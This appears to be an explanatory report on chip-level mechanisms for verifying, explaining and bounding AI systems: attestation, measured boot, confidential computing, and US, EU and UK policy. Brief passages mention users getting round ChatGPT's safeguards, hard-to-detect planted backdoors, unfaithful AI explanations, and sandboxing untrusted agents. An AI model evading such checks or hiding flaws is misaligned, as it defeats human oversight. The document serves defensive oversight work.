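# Hardware designs that support verifiable, explainable and bounded AI systems

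## What verifiable, explainable and bounded mean for a chip

Hardware for verifiable, explainable and bounded AI consists of the chips, circuit boards and server arrangements that help outsiders check what an AI system computed, help people understand its decisions, and keep its behaviour within stated limits. The field draws on computer security, on the safety engineering of vehicles and industrial plant, and more recently on proposals to regulate AI through the computing power it uses. A system is *verifiable* if someone other than its operator can check a stated claim about it. It is *explainable* if it gives people a usable and accurate account of how it made a decision. It is *bounded* if a quantity such as its response time or amount of computing stays within a stated limit under stated conditions.

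These demands differ greatly from one machine to another. For example, a camera unit behind a car's windscreen might have a small chip that runs a neural network to detect vehicles and pedestrians and can command the brakes. It has milliseconds to act and cannot rely on an outside connection. A hospital's doctors might use a large language model to summarise patient records and suggest drug doses, with a hosting company running the model in its data centre. A few seconds' delay is harmless in this case, but the hospital never sees the machine that holds its patients' data.

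### From silicon to model weights

A neural network is a large set of numbers, the *weights*, and a series of multiplications and additions that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Training* finds the weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error in each output, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. For the largest models, this can occupy thousands of chips for months. *Inference* applies the finished weights to new input. For example, a network might take an image and output "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead", or take a doctor's question and produce a reply one word or part of a word at a time. The camera unit and the hospital's model both do only inference, but the hosting company could use the same machines for training, which matters to anyone who wants to restrict training alone.

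A question from the hospital arrives at the data centre over a *network link*. The *host computer*, built around an ordinary processor, passes it to the *accelerator*, a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU). The weights are stored in fast *memory* beside the accelerator because they are far too large to fit on the chip. The accelerator's *firmware* is the low-level software that starts and controls it. The camera unit has most of these parts on one chip, and its network link connects it to the rest of the car.

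A fault or substitution at any layer can make a claim about the whole system false. For example, the right accelerator with the wrong weights in memory is a different AI system. Some layers are also easier to tamper with than others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that anyone who runs a machine can easily replace its ordinary software, whereas a device with secure boot accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some schemes depend on several layers working together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines one in which whoever loads a job declares whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. System software then checks the declaration against the code or the data as the job runs.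 This requires a secure boot that leaves evidence of tampering, since otherwise the operator could replace the software that does the checking.

### A claim, a checker and a setting

"Verifiable", "explainable" and "bounded" become requirements an engineer can build to only when someone has written down what claim is at issue, who will check it, and in what setting it has to hold.

The claim comes first because many claims cannot be verified by any hardware. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Its examples range from a promise to follow specified protocols for using data, which an auditor could compare with records, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which nobody could design a circuit to check. The paper also notes that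 narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that the public mostly cares about the general ones.

How much the hardware has to do depends on who is checking. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Such figures are not verified under the definition above. Within one country, a cloud provider might be the trusted go-between. Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states could agree on any party to trust with such a deep view of their AI programmes. If they could not, the evidence would have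 to come from a device that both sides can inspect. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* cites the odometer as a precedent, because it let used-car sellers prove the mileage to buyers who had no reason to believe them.

The setting is the easiest of the three to forget. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes it explicit in a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A *safety specification*, which corresponds to the claim, describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier*, which corresponds to the checker, supplies a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. A *world model*, which corresponds to the setting, describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the guarantee holds only relative to that model. The paper also shows how a plain test result depends on its setting. If an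 automated car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of road with the same kind of traffic. If other drivers start behaving more aggressively around automated cars, the inference may no longer hold, even though the car has not changed. Even if traffic stays the same, a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million without a failure, and it takes roughly three million clean miles to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per million.

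Explainability requires checking that an explanation is both understood and accurate, and the two checks often need different people. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, requires an explainable system to supply evidence or reasons that the intended recipient understands and that correctly reflect how the system reached its output. A doctor can judge whether she understands the reasons for a suggested dose, but it usually takes someone with access to the model's workings to judge whether they are the real ones. The paper rightly separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can give an invented reason for a correct dose or a faithful reason for a wrong one. Its remaining principle, *knowledge limits*, is close to a bound. It requires the system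 to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough, so a program for classifying birds, given a picture of an apple, should answer that it found no bird.

"Bounded" is the loosest of the three words, because the limit can fall on quite different things:

- **Response time.** The limit has to cover the slowest case. If one camera frame in 10,000 takes too long, a camera taking 30 frames a second will be late about every five and a half minutes, however good its average.
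- **Error rate.** A designer can lower it by duplicating components. Dalrymple and colleagues give the arithmetic: two components that each fail at most once in *n* uses fail together at most once in *n*² uses, provided that their failures are independent.
- **Permitted actions.** The camera unit may request braking but may not steer.
- **Amount of compute.** The EU threshold is of this sort, although crossing it brings duties and not a stop.
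- **Location.** The machines must stay at a named site or in a named country.

Limits on compute and location apply to the hardware and don't address the quality of the output. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that hardware might one day report these limits, along with the configuration of a training cluster, in a form that can be checked.

### Requirements for the camera unit and the hospital's model

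The legal background to the camera unit in the United States is FMVSS 127, a standard from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, that requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. The system must apply the brakes at any forward speed above 6.2 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. The standard gave carmakers until September 1, 2029, to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that further regulatory action, litigation and a freeze under the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

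The designer still has to translate a braking system's performance requirements into figures for a chip. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, so 50 milliseconds is a plausible allowance for the camera's share of the work. That figure and the others below are illustrative and don't come from any rule.

| Requirement | Claim | Checker | Setting |
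|---|---|---|---|
| Camera unit, verifiable | The unit was running the approved firmware and weights | A crash investigator with no tie to the carmaker | Any of the last 1,000 journeys |
| Camera unit, explainable | For each brake command the unit keeps two seconds of images and marks the object that triggered it; masking that object cancels the command in at least 95 of 100 replays | The investigator reads the record; a test laboratory runs the replays | Daylight, darkness and rain |
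| Camera unit, bounded | The brake command leaves the unit within 50 milliseconds of the image reaching the chip | The test laboratory, using its own clock | Chip temperatures from −40 to 105 °C, with all the unit's other functions running |
| Hospital model, verifiable | Every answer came from the weights that the hospital approved | The hospital's security team, without relying on the host's word | Every server that takes the hospital's requests, spare ones included, on every day of the contract |
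| Hospital model, explainable | Each suggested dose comes with the passages of the patient's record behind it; deleting them changes the suggestion in at least 90 of 100 sampled cases | The prescribing doctor reads the passages; a clinical safety officer does the sampling | Adult inpatients with records in English |
| Hospital model, bounded | Only 16 listed servers at one named site ever hold patient data in readable form | A data-protection auditor | Normal running, maintenance and server failure |

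Most of the difficulty lies in the last column. A hosting company that satisfies the hospital's requirements on an ordinary day may be tempted to send requests to an unlisted server when a listed one breaks down. Requirements can also conflict. In the camera unit, saving two seconds of images uses memory bandwidth that the braking network needs to meet its 50-millisecond deadline, so the laboratory has to test that deadline while the recorder is running.

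### What hardware can add

The idea that hardware could help support such claims dates back to at least April 2020, when Brundage and colleagues set it out in a 59-author report that grew out of a workshop the year before. They described an AI system as software running on hardware under the direction of people in an institution, and looked for mechanisms in all three that could support claims about AI. For hardware, they recommended that industry and academia develop security features for accelerators, that at least one AI laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, and that governments pay for computing power so that academics could test industry's claims.

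Parts of the report by Brundage and colleagues are now out of date. When it was written, *secure enclaves*, areas in which a program can run isolated from the rest of the machine, existed on general-purpose chips but not on specialised AI accelerators. The report cited an experiment in which training a small image network inside a processor's enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data and reached 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.3 minutes and 92.4 per cent outside it. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, has since added confidential computing, its version of this protection. Progress on measurement has been slower. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already contains counters for arithmetic operations, data traffic and power, but Ansari rates them as weak evidence against an owner who means to cheat, because they were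 designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

Hardware's main advantage over software is isolation. If a monitoring program runs on the hosting company's server, the company's administrators can alter both the program and whatever it monitors. Petrie and Aarne propose moving the check to a separate "guarantee processor" inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. In their most robust design, this processor sits on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, so the check does not depend on trusting what happens inside the accelerator. They guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases and perhaps 5 per cent where regulation demanded it.

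A chip can also store a cryptographic key where no program can read it, next to a circuit that signs messages with the key. If the key were in an ordinary file, anyone who controlled the operating system could copy it and sign anything with it on another machine. Because the key never leaves the chip, a signature made with it shows that this chip signed the message. Such signatures are the basis of attestation, a signed report that identifies a chip's hardware and the firmware and software running on it.

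Dedicated hardware can also make timing more predictable. On a general-purpose computer, how long a calculation takes depends on what else is using the memory and when the operating system interrupts. Software can detect that an answer came late, but it has limited ways to stop another component from overusing a shared memory channel. The designer of the camera chip can reserve memory for the braking network and fix the order of its operations, so that every frame takes very nearly the same number of clock cycles. At a billion cycles a second, the 50-millisecond allowance is 50 million cycles.

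Other limits come from a missing connection. If no wire runs from the camera unit to the steering, directly or through another computer, no error in the camera unit's software can turn the wheel. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a data-centre equivalent, the *data diode*, a link that carries data in one direction only. Auditors could receive a small, pre-agreed stream of information about a data centre's activity, but nobody could use the link to send commands back in.

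All of these protections depend on assumptions about the physical device, and researchers have sometimes broken them. Ansari therefore argues for a standard closer to that of nuclear inspection, where tampering leaves evidence, rather than for hardware that nobody can defeat.

### What hardware cannot add

A chip can show which model ran without showing that the model is safe. If the signed report from the hospital's server matches the approved weights, the hospital can trust that server only as much as it already trusted those weights. That trust came from testing, which can miss a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that a planted flaw can be cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. The attestation for a model with such a flaw would still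 be genuine. The camera unit could likewise run the approved network, answer in 40 milliseconds and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

Hardware evidence can also be sound but cover too little. Brundage and colleagues (2026) use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole organisation from one of its parts. For example, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run them without the service's safeguards. Attestation from a server in the hospital's data centre provides no evidence about a copy of the model running elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Hardware attestation enters only at the highest level, which they judged infeasible at the time of writing but possibly ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Even at that level, they would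 add unannounced inspections, staff interviews and rewards for whistleblowers who disclose computing power that the company has not declared.

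## What governments and research programmes have asked of hardware

Public research plans mostly set hardware designers goals for speed and low energy use. Since 2025 the American government has also wanted AI systems that people can understand and control, but it has mainly asked software developers for them. European law requires records, human oversight and robustness from certain AI systems and leaves the choice of chip to the manufacturer. Anyone specifying a chip to meet these demands must therefore work out the hardware requirements themselves.

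### Research plans that ask for performance

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), written under President Biden, set US federal research goals for AI. The council links the rise of deep learning to graphics processors and other accelerators, with their gains in memory, clock speed, parallel operation and energy efficiency. It calls for further hardware advances, including chips optimised for AI algorithms, "neuromorphic" processors inspired by the organisation of the brain, and better data storage. It also suggests using AI to improve hardware, for example by reducing the traffic between a supercomputer's processors and its memory, and imagines supercomputers that reconfigure themselves after a fault without human help. This comes close to a demand for bounded behaviour, but the council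 sets no limit on how long recovery could take or how many wrong results the machine could produce before recovering.

The council also suggested input hardware that selects which data to store in real time according to their importance, whereas simpler equipment stores everything at fixed intervals. This was meant to handle the large volumes of data from simulations, scientific instruments and sensor networks. The idea also bears on verification, though the council didn't present it that way. In the camera unit, it would determine which images a crash investigator could later see. A chip that discarded images of a road it had classified as empty would save memory, but it would also discard the evidence when the network had failed to detect a pedestrian.

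The plan's safety strategy contains no recommendations specific to chips. It focuses on how much testing is enough for a system that is not fully explainable and may respond differently to the same input. It recommends research on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), programming languages and compilers for more robust AI, and ways to verify each subsystem independently before evaluating the whole. Some of this could reasonably be read as applying to hardware, since a compiler translates a network into instructions for a particular chip, and the chip is itself a subsystem that someone has to verify. But the council did not make that connection explicit. It placed explainability under a different strategy, on ethics and law, together with metrics for "verifiable accountability".

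In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the plan to secure America's position as the world leader in AI, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also called for a new research plan, but the government does not appear to have published one.

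*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) is more recent guidance from the heads of the White House science and budget offices to agencies preparing their fiscal year 2028 budgets. It makes semiconductors one of six national missions and calls for finer lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), three-dimensional packaging that stacks chips together, and new materials. It also calls for federal computing to offer things the commercial market does not, such as highly secure data centres for sensitive research and specialised AI accelerators. This kind of security keeps intruders out but does not let outsiders check what the data centre's operator is doing, so it falls short of verifiability.

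In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought did not ask for interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs. They told agencies to avoid AI fields that already have abundant private funding and to favour work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. Hardware for checking AI companies' claims seems to qualify, since a company that buys chips gains little from paying extra so that others can check on it.

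### Interpretability and secure computing on separate lists

In August 2026 the administration did name interpretability as a priority. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) includes an updated list of technologies critical to national security, each with examples of what it covers. "Interpretability and control" appears under artificial intelligence, next to robustness against attack and the identification of autonomous agents. The items closest to verifiable hardware appear under other headings:

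- **Future computing** includes technologies for "high security computing", which the White House does not define, and computing devices for use in the field.
- **Information management and cybersecurity** includes the security and assurance of the computing supply chain.
- **Semiconductors** includes specialised hardware components for AI, with nothing about what those components should make checkable.

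The division could matter because the White House intends to follow the strategy with a more detailed plan for each technology. The AI plan had not yet appeared when The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) covered the strategy. A tamper-evident record of a model's internal calculations needs both interpretability and secure chips. If the AI plan deals with the first and a separate computing plan deals with the second, the people drafting each plan would have no clear reason to ask for such a record. But the White House describes its examples as illustrative, so their placement may mean very little.

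The strategy's passage on redundancy in national infrastructure also applies well to chips. The White House distinguishes three kinds: putting copies in different places, holding a reserve, and performing the same function with systems that do not share the same weaknesses. Its example of the third is the American nuclear deterrent, which is divided among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers so that no single breakthrough defeats all of it. Two identical braking chips in a car provide only the first kind. If one burns out, the other can take over, but a design error will affect both at once. The benefit that Dalrymple and colleagues calculated for duplicated components requires the third kind.

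The government has also started work on secure computing. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the president told agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to develop a roadmap for high-security computing. NIST has issued an initial draft, SP 800-239, that analyses threats and security gaps in the computing environments of AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. Both come closer to the hospital's requirements than anything in the budget guidance, because they concern the machines that run a hosted model. Because they are still only an instruction to write a roadmap and an early draft, a buyer could not yet hold a hosting company to either.

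### The Action Plan's call for interpretability, control and robustness

The Action Plan of July 2025 contains the clearest American request for AI that people can understand and keep within limits. It told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. Its stated reason, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The programme it described has no hardware component, though a month earlier *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had proposed a wider federal effort that would include securing AI hardware and infrastructure.

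The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan as a whole. It found that, by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed 7, partly implemented 54 and was still working on another 9. For the remaining 33, it found no public evidence either way. The centre judged that the administration had done best on recommendations a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that required building or funding something.

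The interpretability recommendation fits that pattern. DARPA responded with a research programme for universities, and its *AI Forge* (2026) lists the programme's goals. The agency set them after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, 129 institutions had joined by late August, but no research project was active.

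Of the research plans, DARPA's AI Forge comes closest to asking for systems that are verifiable, explainable and bounded. DARPA wants "strong, verifiable evidence of bounded, auditable, and reliable model behavior", and sets out fifteen challenges across interpretability, control and robustness. All fifteen concern models and the software around them, but several would be hard to meet without support from the chip.

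In its interpretability challenges, DARPA asks for methods that show which internal mechanism produced a decision and how that mechanism behaves under stress. Many existing methods show only that an input feature was associated with the decision. DARPA also wants tools that keep verifiable records of long interactions, because an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) may fail many steps after the event that caused the failure. It warns that automated explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful narratives", so it asks for continuous checks on them. Hardware could help by repeating calculations exactly. An investigator who wants to know whether one internal value caused a braking command can rerun the frame with that value changed. If the chip gives slightly different results each time it runs the same frame, the investigator can't be sure what the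 change did.

Of the control challenges, hardware is best placed to address provenance, which DARPA frames as the question "What exactly is running?" The agency suggests cryptographic signatures on software and models, secure registries to store them, reproducible training procedures, and tests that compare the behaviour of successive versions. Signatures and registries establish which model the hospital approved, but not whether the hosting company's server loaded it this morning, which depends on the machine. DARPA never mentions chips, although it wants provenance to extend from training to deployment, and a complete answer would have to include them.

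A further challenge concerns sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA asks for verifiable bounds on an agent's actions, permissions and information flow, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Because approving every action in advance would be slow, DARPA suggests doing so only when the stakes are high, and using later monitoring and statistical checks for the rest. For example, if an agent takes 2,000 actions and each approval takes 50 milliseconds, approving all of them adds 100 seconds to the task, while approving only the riskiest 5 per cent adds 5 seconds. A circuit that checked in a microsecond whether an action used a permitted memory address or network destination would add 2 milliseconds for all 2,000. Such a circuit could apply only simple rules, so it could block a message to a forbidden address but could not tell whether a message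 to a permitted one was misleading.

DARPA also wants to correct an agent while it runs, by overriding its instructions, adjusting its internal values or withdrawing its access to a tool. It calls for low delay and high reliability but gives no figure for either, and its other challenges also lack figures. That is reasonable in an invitation to researchers, who may not know what is achievable, but a test laboratory could not pass or fail a design without figures.

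GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* outlines a second cycle of the agenda, with nine topics instead of fifteen. One of the nine is "Enforce Authorized Bounds", and none of the topic headings refers to chips. The new cycle adds a fourth area, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Assurance matters for hardware because chips age and suppliers revise firmware, so evidence gathered when a system enters service may not describe the system two years later.

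### CLARA and Bordeaux

Two other DARPA programmes of 2026 take opposite approaches to the problem. One, CLARA, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step. DARPA's idea of assurance here includes both verifiability and explainability, so a logical proof must support the answer and a person must be able to follow the proof. This is a stronger requirement than most of those in AI Forge, but CLARA is a software programme. A proof from such a system shows that the conclusion follows from the rules, provided that the computer carried out the steps correctly. That depends on the hardware, which CLARA does not cover.

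DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) invites proposals on "cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI hardware" for a programme with two 18-month technical phases. DARPA says publicly that the research concerns cybersecurity performance in AI, but keeps the rest of the technical content in a classified addendum, open only to organisations with top-secret clearance and access to the programme. Without that access, it is impossible to tell whether Bordeaux calls for verifiable hardware. The work could involve chips that attest to what they are running, chips that resist tampering, or something quite different.

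### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning such demands into law. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, the AI Act imposes four duties that bear on hardware:

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Transparency.** Those who use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
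- **Human oversight.** People must be able to override the system or bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The hospital's model suggests drug doses, so it may count as a medical device, in which case the later date would probably apply. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so it would not bind the camera unit directly. Regulators must still take the same requirements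 into account when they write new vehicle rules for AI.

The Act does not specify which component should satisfy a duty, and in most cases software could. A log file on the hosting company's server would meet a plain reading of the logging duty, even though the company's administrators could edit it. The Act requires logs mainly so that providers, users and authorities can trace problems and monitor the system. It does not require a log to be convincing to someone who distrusts the company keeping it, though a chip that signs its own records would help with that. Makers who follow the industry safety standards for their products may need such hardware anyway.

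The EU also funded the research project that comes closest to the camera unit. SAFEXPLAIN, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from 2022 to 2025, aimed to make deep learning acceptable in machines whose failure could kill people. In conventional safety engineering, designers are expected to trace every requirement to the part of the program that meets it, which is difficult with a trained network because it has no parts that correspond to individual requirements. The project combined methods for explaining a network's predictions, separate components that supervise its output, and techniques for controlling timing on a shared chip. Its partners built demonstrators for cars, trains and spacecraft using NVIDIA's Orin, a commercial chip with ordinary processor cores and a GPU.

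SAFEXPLAIN pursued explainability and bounded behaviour on real hardware, with evidence meant for safety assessors. Its teams worked with an existing NVIDIA chip, so they had to use software to manage competition between programs sharing its memory system.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the research agency ARIA, builds on the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for quantitative safety guarantees, which are a kind of bound. It supports mathematics and software for writing specifications and checking proofs. The programme deals with the chip only as part of the world model, which must describe how the hardware behaves, including how it fails, before a proof about the software can apply to the machine.

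### From public demands to chip requirements

None of these plans, laws and programmes calls for a chip that is verifiable, explainable and bounded. AI Forge has the closest wording, but DARPA addressed it to software researchers. SAFEXPLAIN comes closest in practice, though it accepted an existing chip. Proposals that exported chips should report their location do include a hardware requirement, but only for one bound. A classified programme such as Bordeaux, or a less prominent one, may call for more.

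A designer can still derive testable requirements from what governments have asked for. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the documents. As with an automated car's test miles, trials without a failure cannot rule out a low failure rate. For example, 10,000 trials without a late stop cannot rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which might be too high for a part that goes into millions of cars.

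The last row covers the oldest demand, performance, measured with every other function switched on. Signing, recording and encryption all take time and power, so a supplier that quotes its chip's speed without them overstates the speed the customer will get.

| Public demand | Requirement for the chip | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Show what exactly is running (DARPA) | On request, the chip returns a signed report identifying its firmware and the loaded weights within one second | Load 1,000 versions, each with one small alteration; every report must differ from the approved one |
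| Keep records of events (EU AI Act; DARPA) | The chip numbers, times and signs every command it issues | Delete or change one entry in each of 1,000 copies of the log; a checker outside the company must detect every case |
| Explain the cause of a decision (DARPA) | The chip repeats a recorded calculation with identical results and can output chosen internal values | Replay 10,000 recorded inputs on three chips at different temperatures; every output must match exactly |
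| Enforce limits on permissions and information flow (DARPA) | A circuit that the AI software cannot alter blocks access to memory outside the program's allotted area | Attempt access to every prohibited region under full load; all attempts must fail and appear in the log |
| Let a person halt the system (EU AI Act) | A separate stop signal blocks all output within 10 milliseconds, whatever the accelerator is doing | Send the signal 10,000 times at full load and maximum rated temperature; the slowest response counts |
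| Perform consistently (EU AI Act) | The chip corrects any single wrong bit in the stored weights before using it | Introduce a million single-bit errors at random positions; no output may change |
| Provide high-security computing (White House) | Data leave the chip for external memory only in encrypted form | Process a known pattern while recording the traffic to memory; the pattern must never appear |
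| Improve performance and efficiency (National Science and Technology Council) | The camera chip processes 30 images a second on less than 10 watts with all the functions above running | Measure speed and power over 24 hours, with none of those functions switched off |

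## Establishing which chip, firmware and model are running

A hosting company needs a chain of checks to prove to a hospital which model it is running. The chain begins with a secret key inside the chip and ends with the hospital comparing a signed report with a list of approved values. Each check relies on the one before it, so the hospital can't be more confident in the model's identity than in the chip's.

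### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Verification begins at the *root of trust*, the small part of a chip whose correctness all later security checks assume. In NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, it includes a Device Identity Key, a secret number unique to each chip. NVIDIA burns the key into fuses during manufacturing, so nobody can change it afterwards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reports that only one security processor on the chip can read the key. That processor signs its reports with a second key, which a chain of certificates links to the chip's permanent identity. Anyone with the certificates can check that a signature came from a genuine NVIDIA chip.

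During secure boot, a small security processor on the H100 starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the chip's main control processor before launching it. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA has authenticated firmware since its Volta chips, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added a root of trust on the chip itself and measured boot.

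Secure boot alone leaves a gap, because a two-year-old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature unless the manufacturer has revoked it. *Measured boot* records which version actually loaded. Before each layer of software starts, the layer beneath it runs the new layer's file through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. This number is the *measurement*. The chip then updates a register, a small store that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice:

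new register = hash(old register joined with new measurement)

In a toy version with three-digit numbers, the hash joins the register value and the measurement into one six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. For example, 412 and 305 become 412305, which leaves a remainder of 544.

| Layer | Measurement | Register with approved files | Register with one firmware file changed |
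|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | none | 000 | 000 |
| Boot code | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Firmware | 305 (306 if changed) | 544 | 545 |
| System software | 871 | 509 | 512 |
| Program that runs the model | 268 | 798 | 807 |

The last two files are the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the files measured so far. The toy hash would be useless in practice because someone who had changed the firmware could restore the final value to 798 by choosing a program with a measurement of 259. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a proper hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits. Real servers spread their measurements over several registers and reports, but a changed file shows up in the same way.

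The hospital also needs to know that the measurements are current. Otherwise the hosting company could save a report, replace the firmware and then resend the old report. The hospital therefore sends a *challenge* containing a fresh random number, and the chip includes that number in the report before signing it. Finally, the hospital compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer publishes for each approved version.

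### Attesting the hospital's server

The accelerator's report covers the accelerator and its firmware, but not the program that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the accelerator's report together with measurements from the server's main processor. Only after both match the reference values does the customer release secrets such as the key that decrypts the model. The hospital could use this arrangement as follows:

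1. The hospital and the model's supplier agree on a software package. It contains the program that runs the model and the hash of the approved weights, and the program refuses to load weights with any other hash.
2. The hosting company starts the package in a *confidential virtual machine*, a protected area that behaves like a separate computer. The processor measures the package as it loads. The virtual machine creates a pair of communication keys, and the processor puts the public one in its report.
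3. The hospital sends its random number, and the processor and every accelerator return signed reports.
4. The hospital checks the signatures, the measurements and the identity of each chip. If each of its 16 listed servers has eight accelerators, the list has 128 accelerator identities.
5. If everything matches, the hospital releases the key to the weights. It encrypts every question with the communication key from the report, so that only this virtual machine can read it.

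Suppose the hosting company updates the accelerators' firmware overnight to a genuine NVIDIA version that the hospital has not yet approved. Secure boot accepts it, but one measurement no longer matches, so the hospital withholds the key and the server cannot decrypt the weights. This happens whether the update is malicious or routine, so the hospital needs to approve new versions before the company installs them. Otherwise, a harmless update could take all 16 servers out of service by morning.

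The check also keeps the company from using an unlisted spare when a listed server fails, because the spare never receives the key. NVIDIA notes that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual questions. This single check covers later answers only because the encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine that the hospital checked. The hospital has to repeat attestation after a restart.

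The camera unit has no remote verifier like the hospital to send it a random number. It could instead sign a record of its measurements at the start of each journey and include a counter that only goes up. An investigator who found records 4,001 to 5,000 with number 4,730 missing would know that someone had removed it. Hashing 100 megabytes of weights at a gigabyte a second would add a tenth of a second to each start.

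### Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs

*Confidential computing* prevents the hosting company from reading patients' records in the server's memory while the server is processing them, which attestation alone would not do. It starts with the main processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server, including the company's own operating system, never holds. Intel and AMD both sell processors that do this, and NVIDIA's version requires one of them.

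The patient data must then cross to the accelerator over an ordinary connection that the company could tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the processor and accelerator protect this traffic. At start-up they agree on a secret key. The processor encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared area of memory called a *bounce buffer*, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any alteration. Both ends count the messages, so an old one sent again fails the check. Newer processors and accelerators can encrypt the connection directly and skip the buffer.

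Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory for it to work on them. A hardware barrier protects them there by blocking access from outside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that data stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory too, but they measured speed and did not examine the security design. For the H100, Gu and colleagues are the better guide. Whether the memory is encrypted matters mainly to a hospital that worries about someone opening the chip's package, rather than about the company's administrators.

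A large model needs several accelerators, which exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. On Hopper systems, NVIDIA puts eight accelerators and the four switches that join them into one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the accelerators, but NVIDIA leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic and allows up to eight accelerators in one virtual machine. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends encryption across a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native speed for it, but that is the manufacturer's claim.

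In confidential mode, remote maintenance tools can detect little more than whether the card is healthy, and NVIDIA disables the performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. Showing how much computing a machine has done on confidential workloads therefore requires a method that doesn't use those counters.

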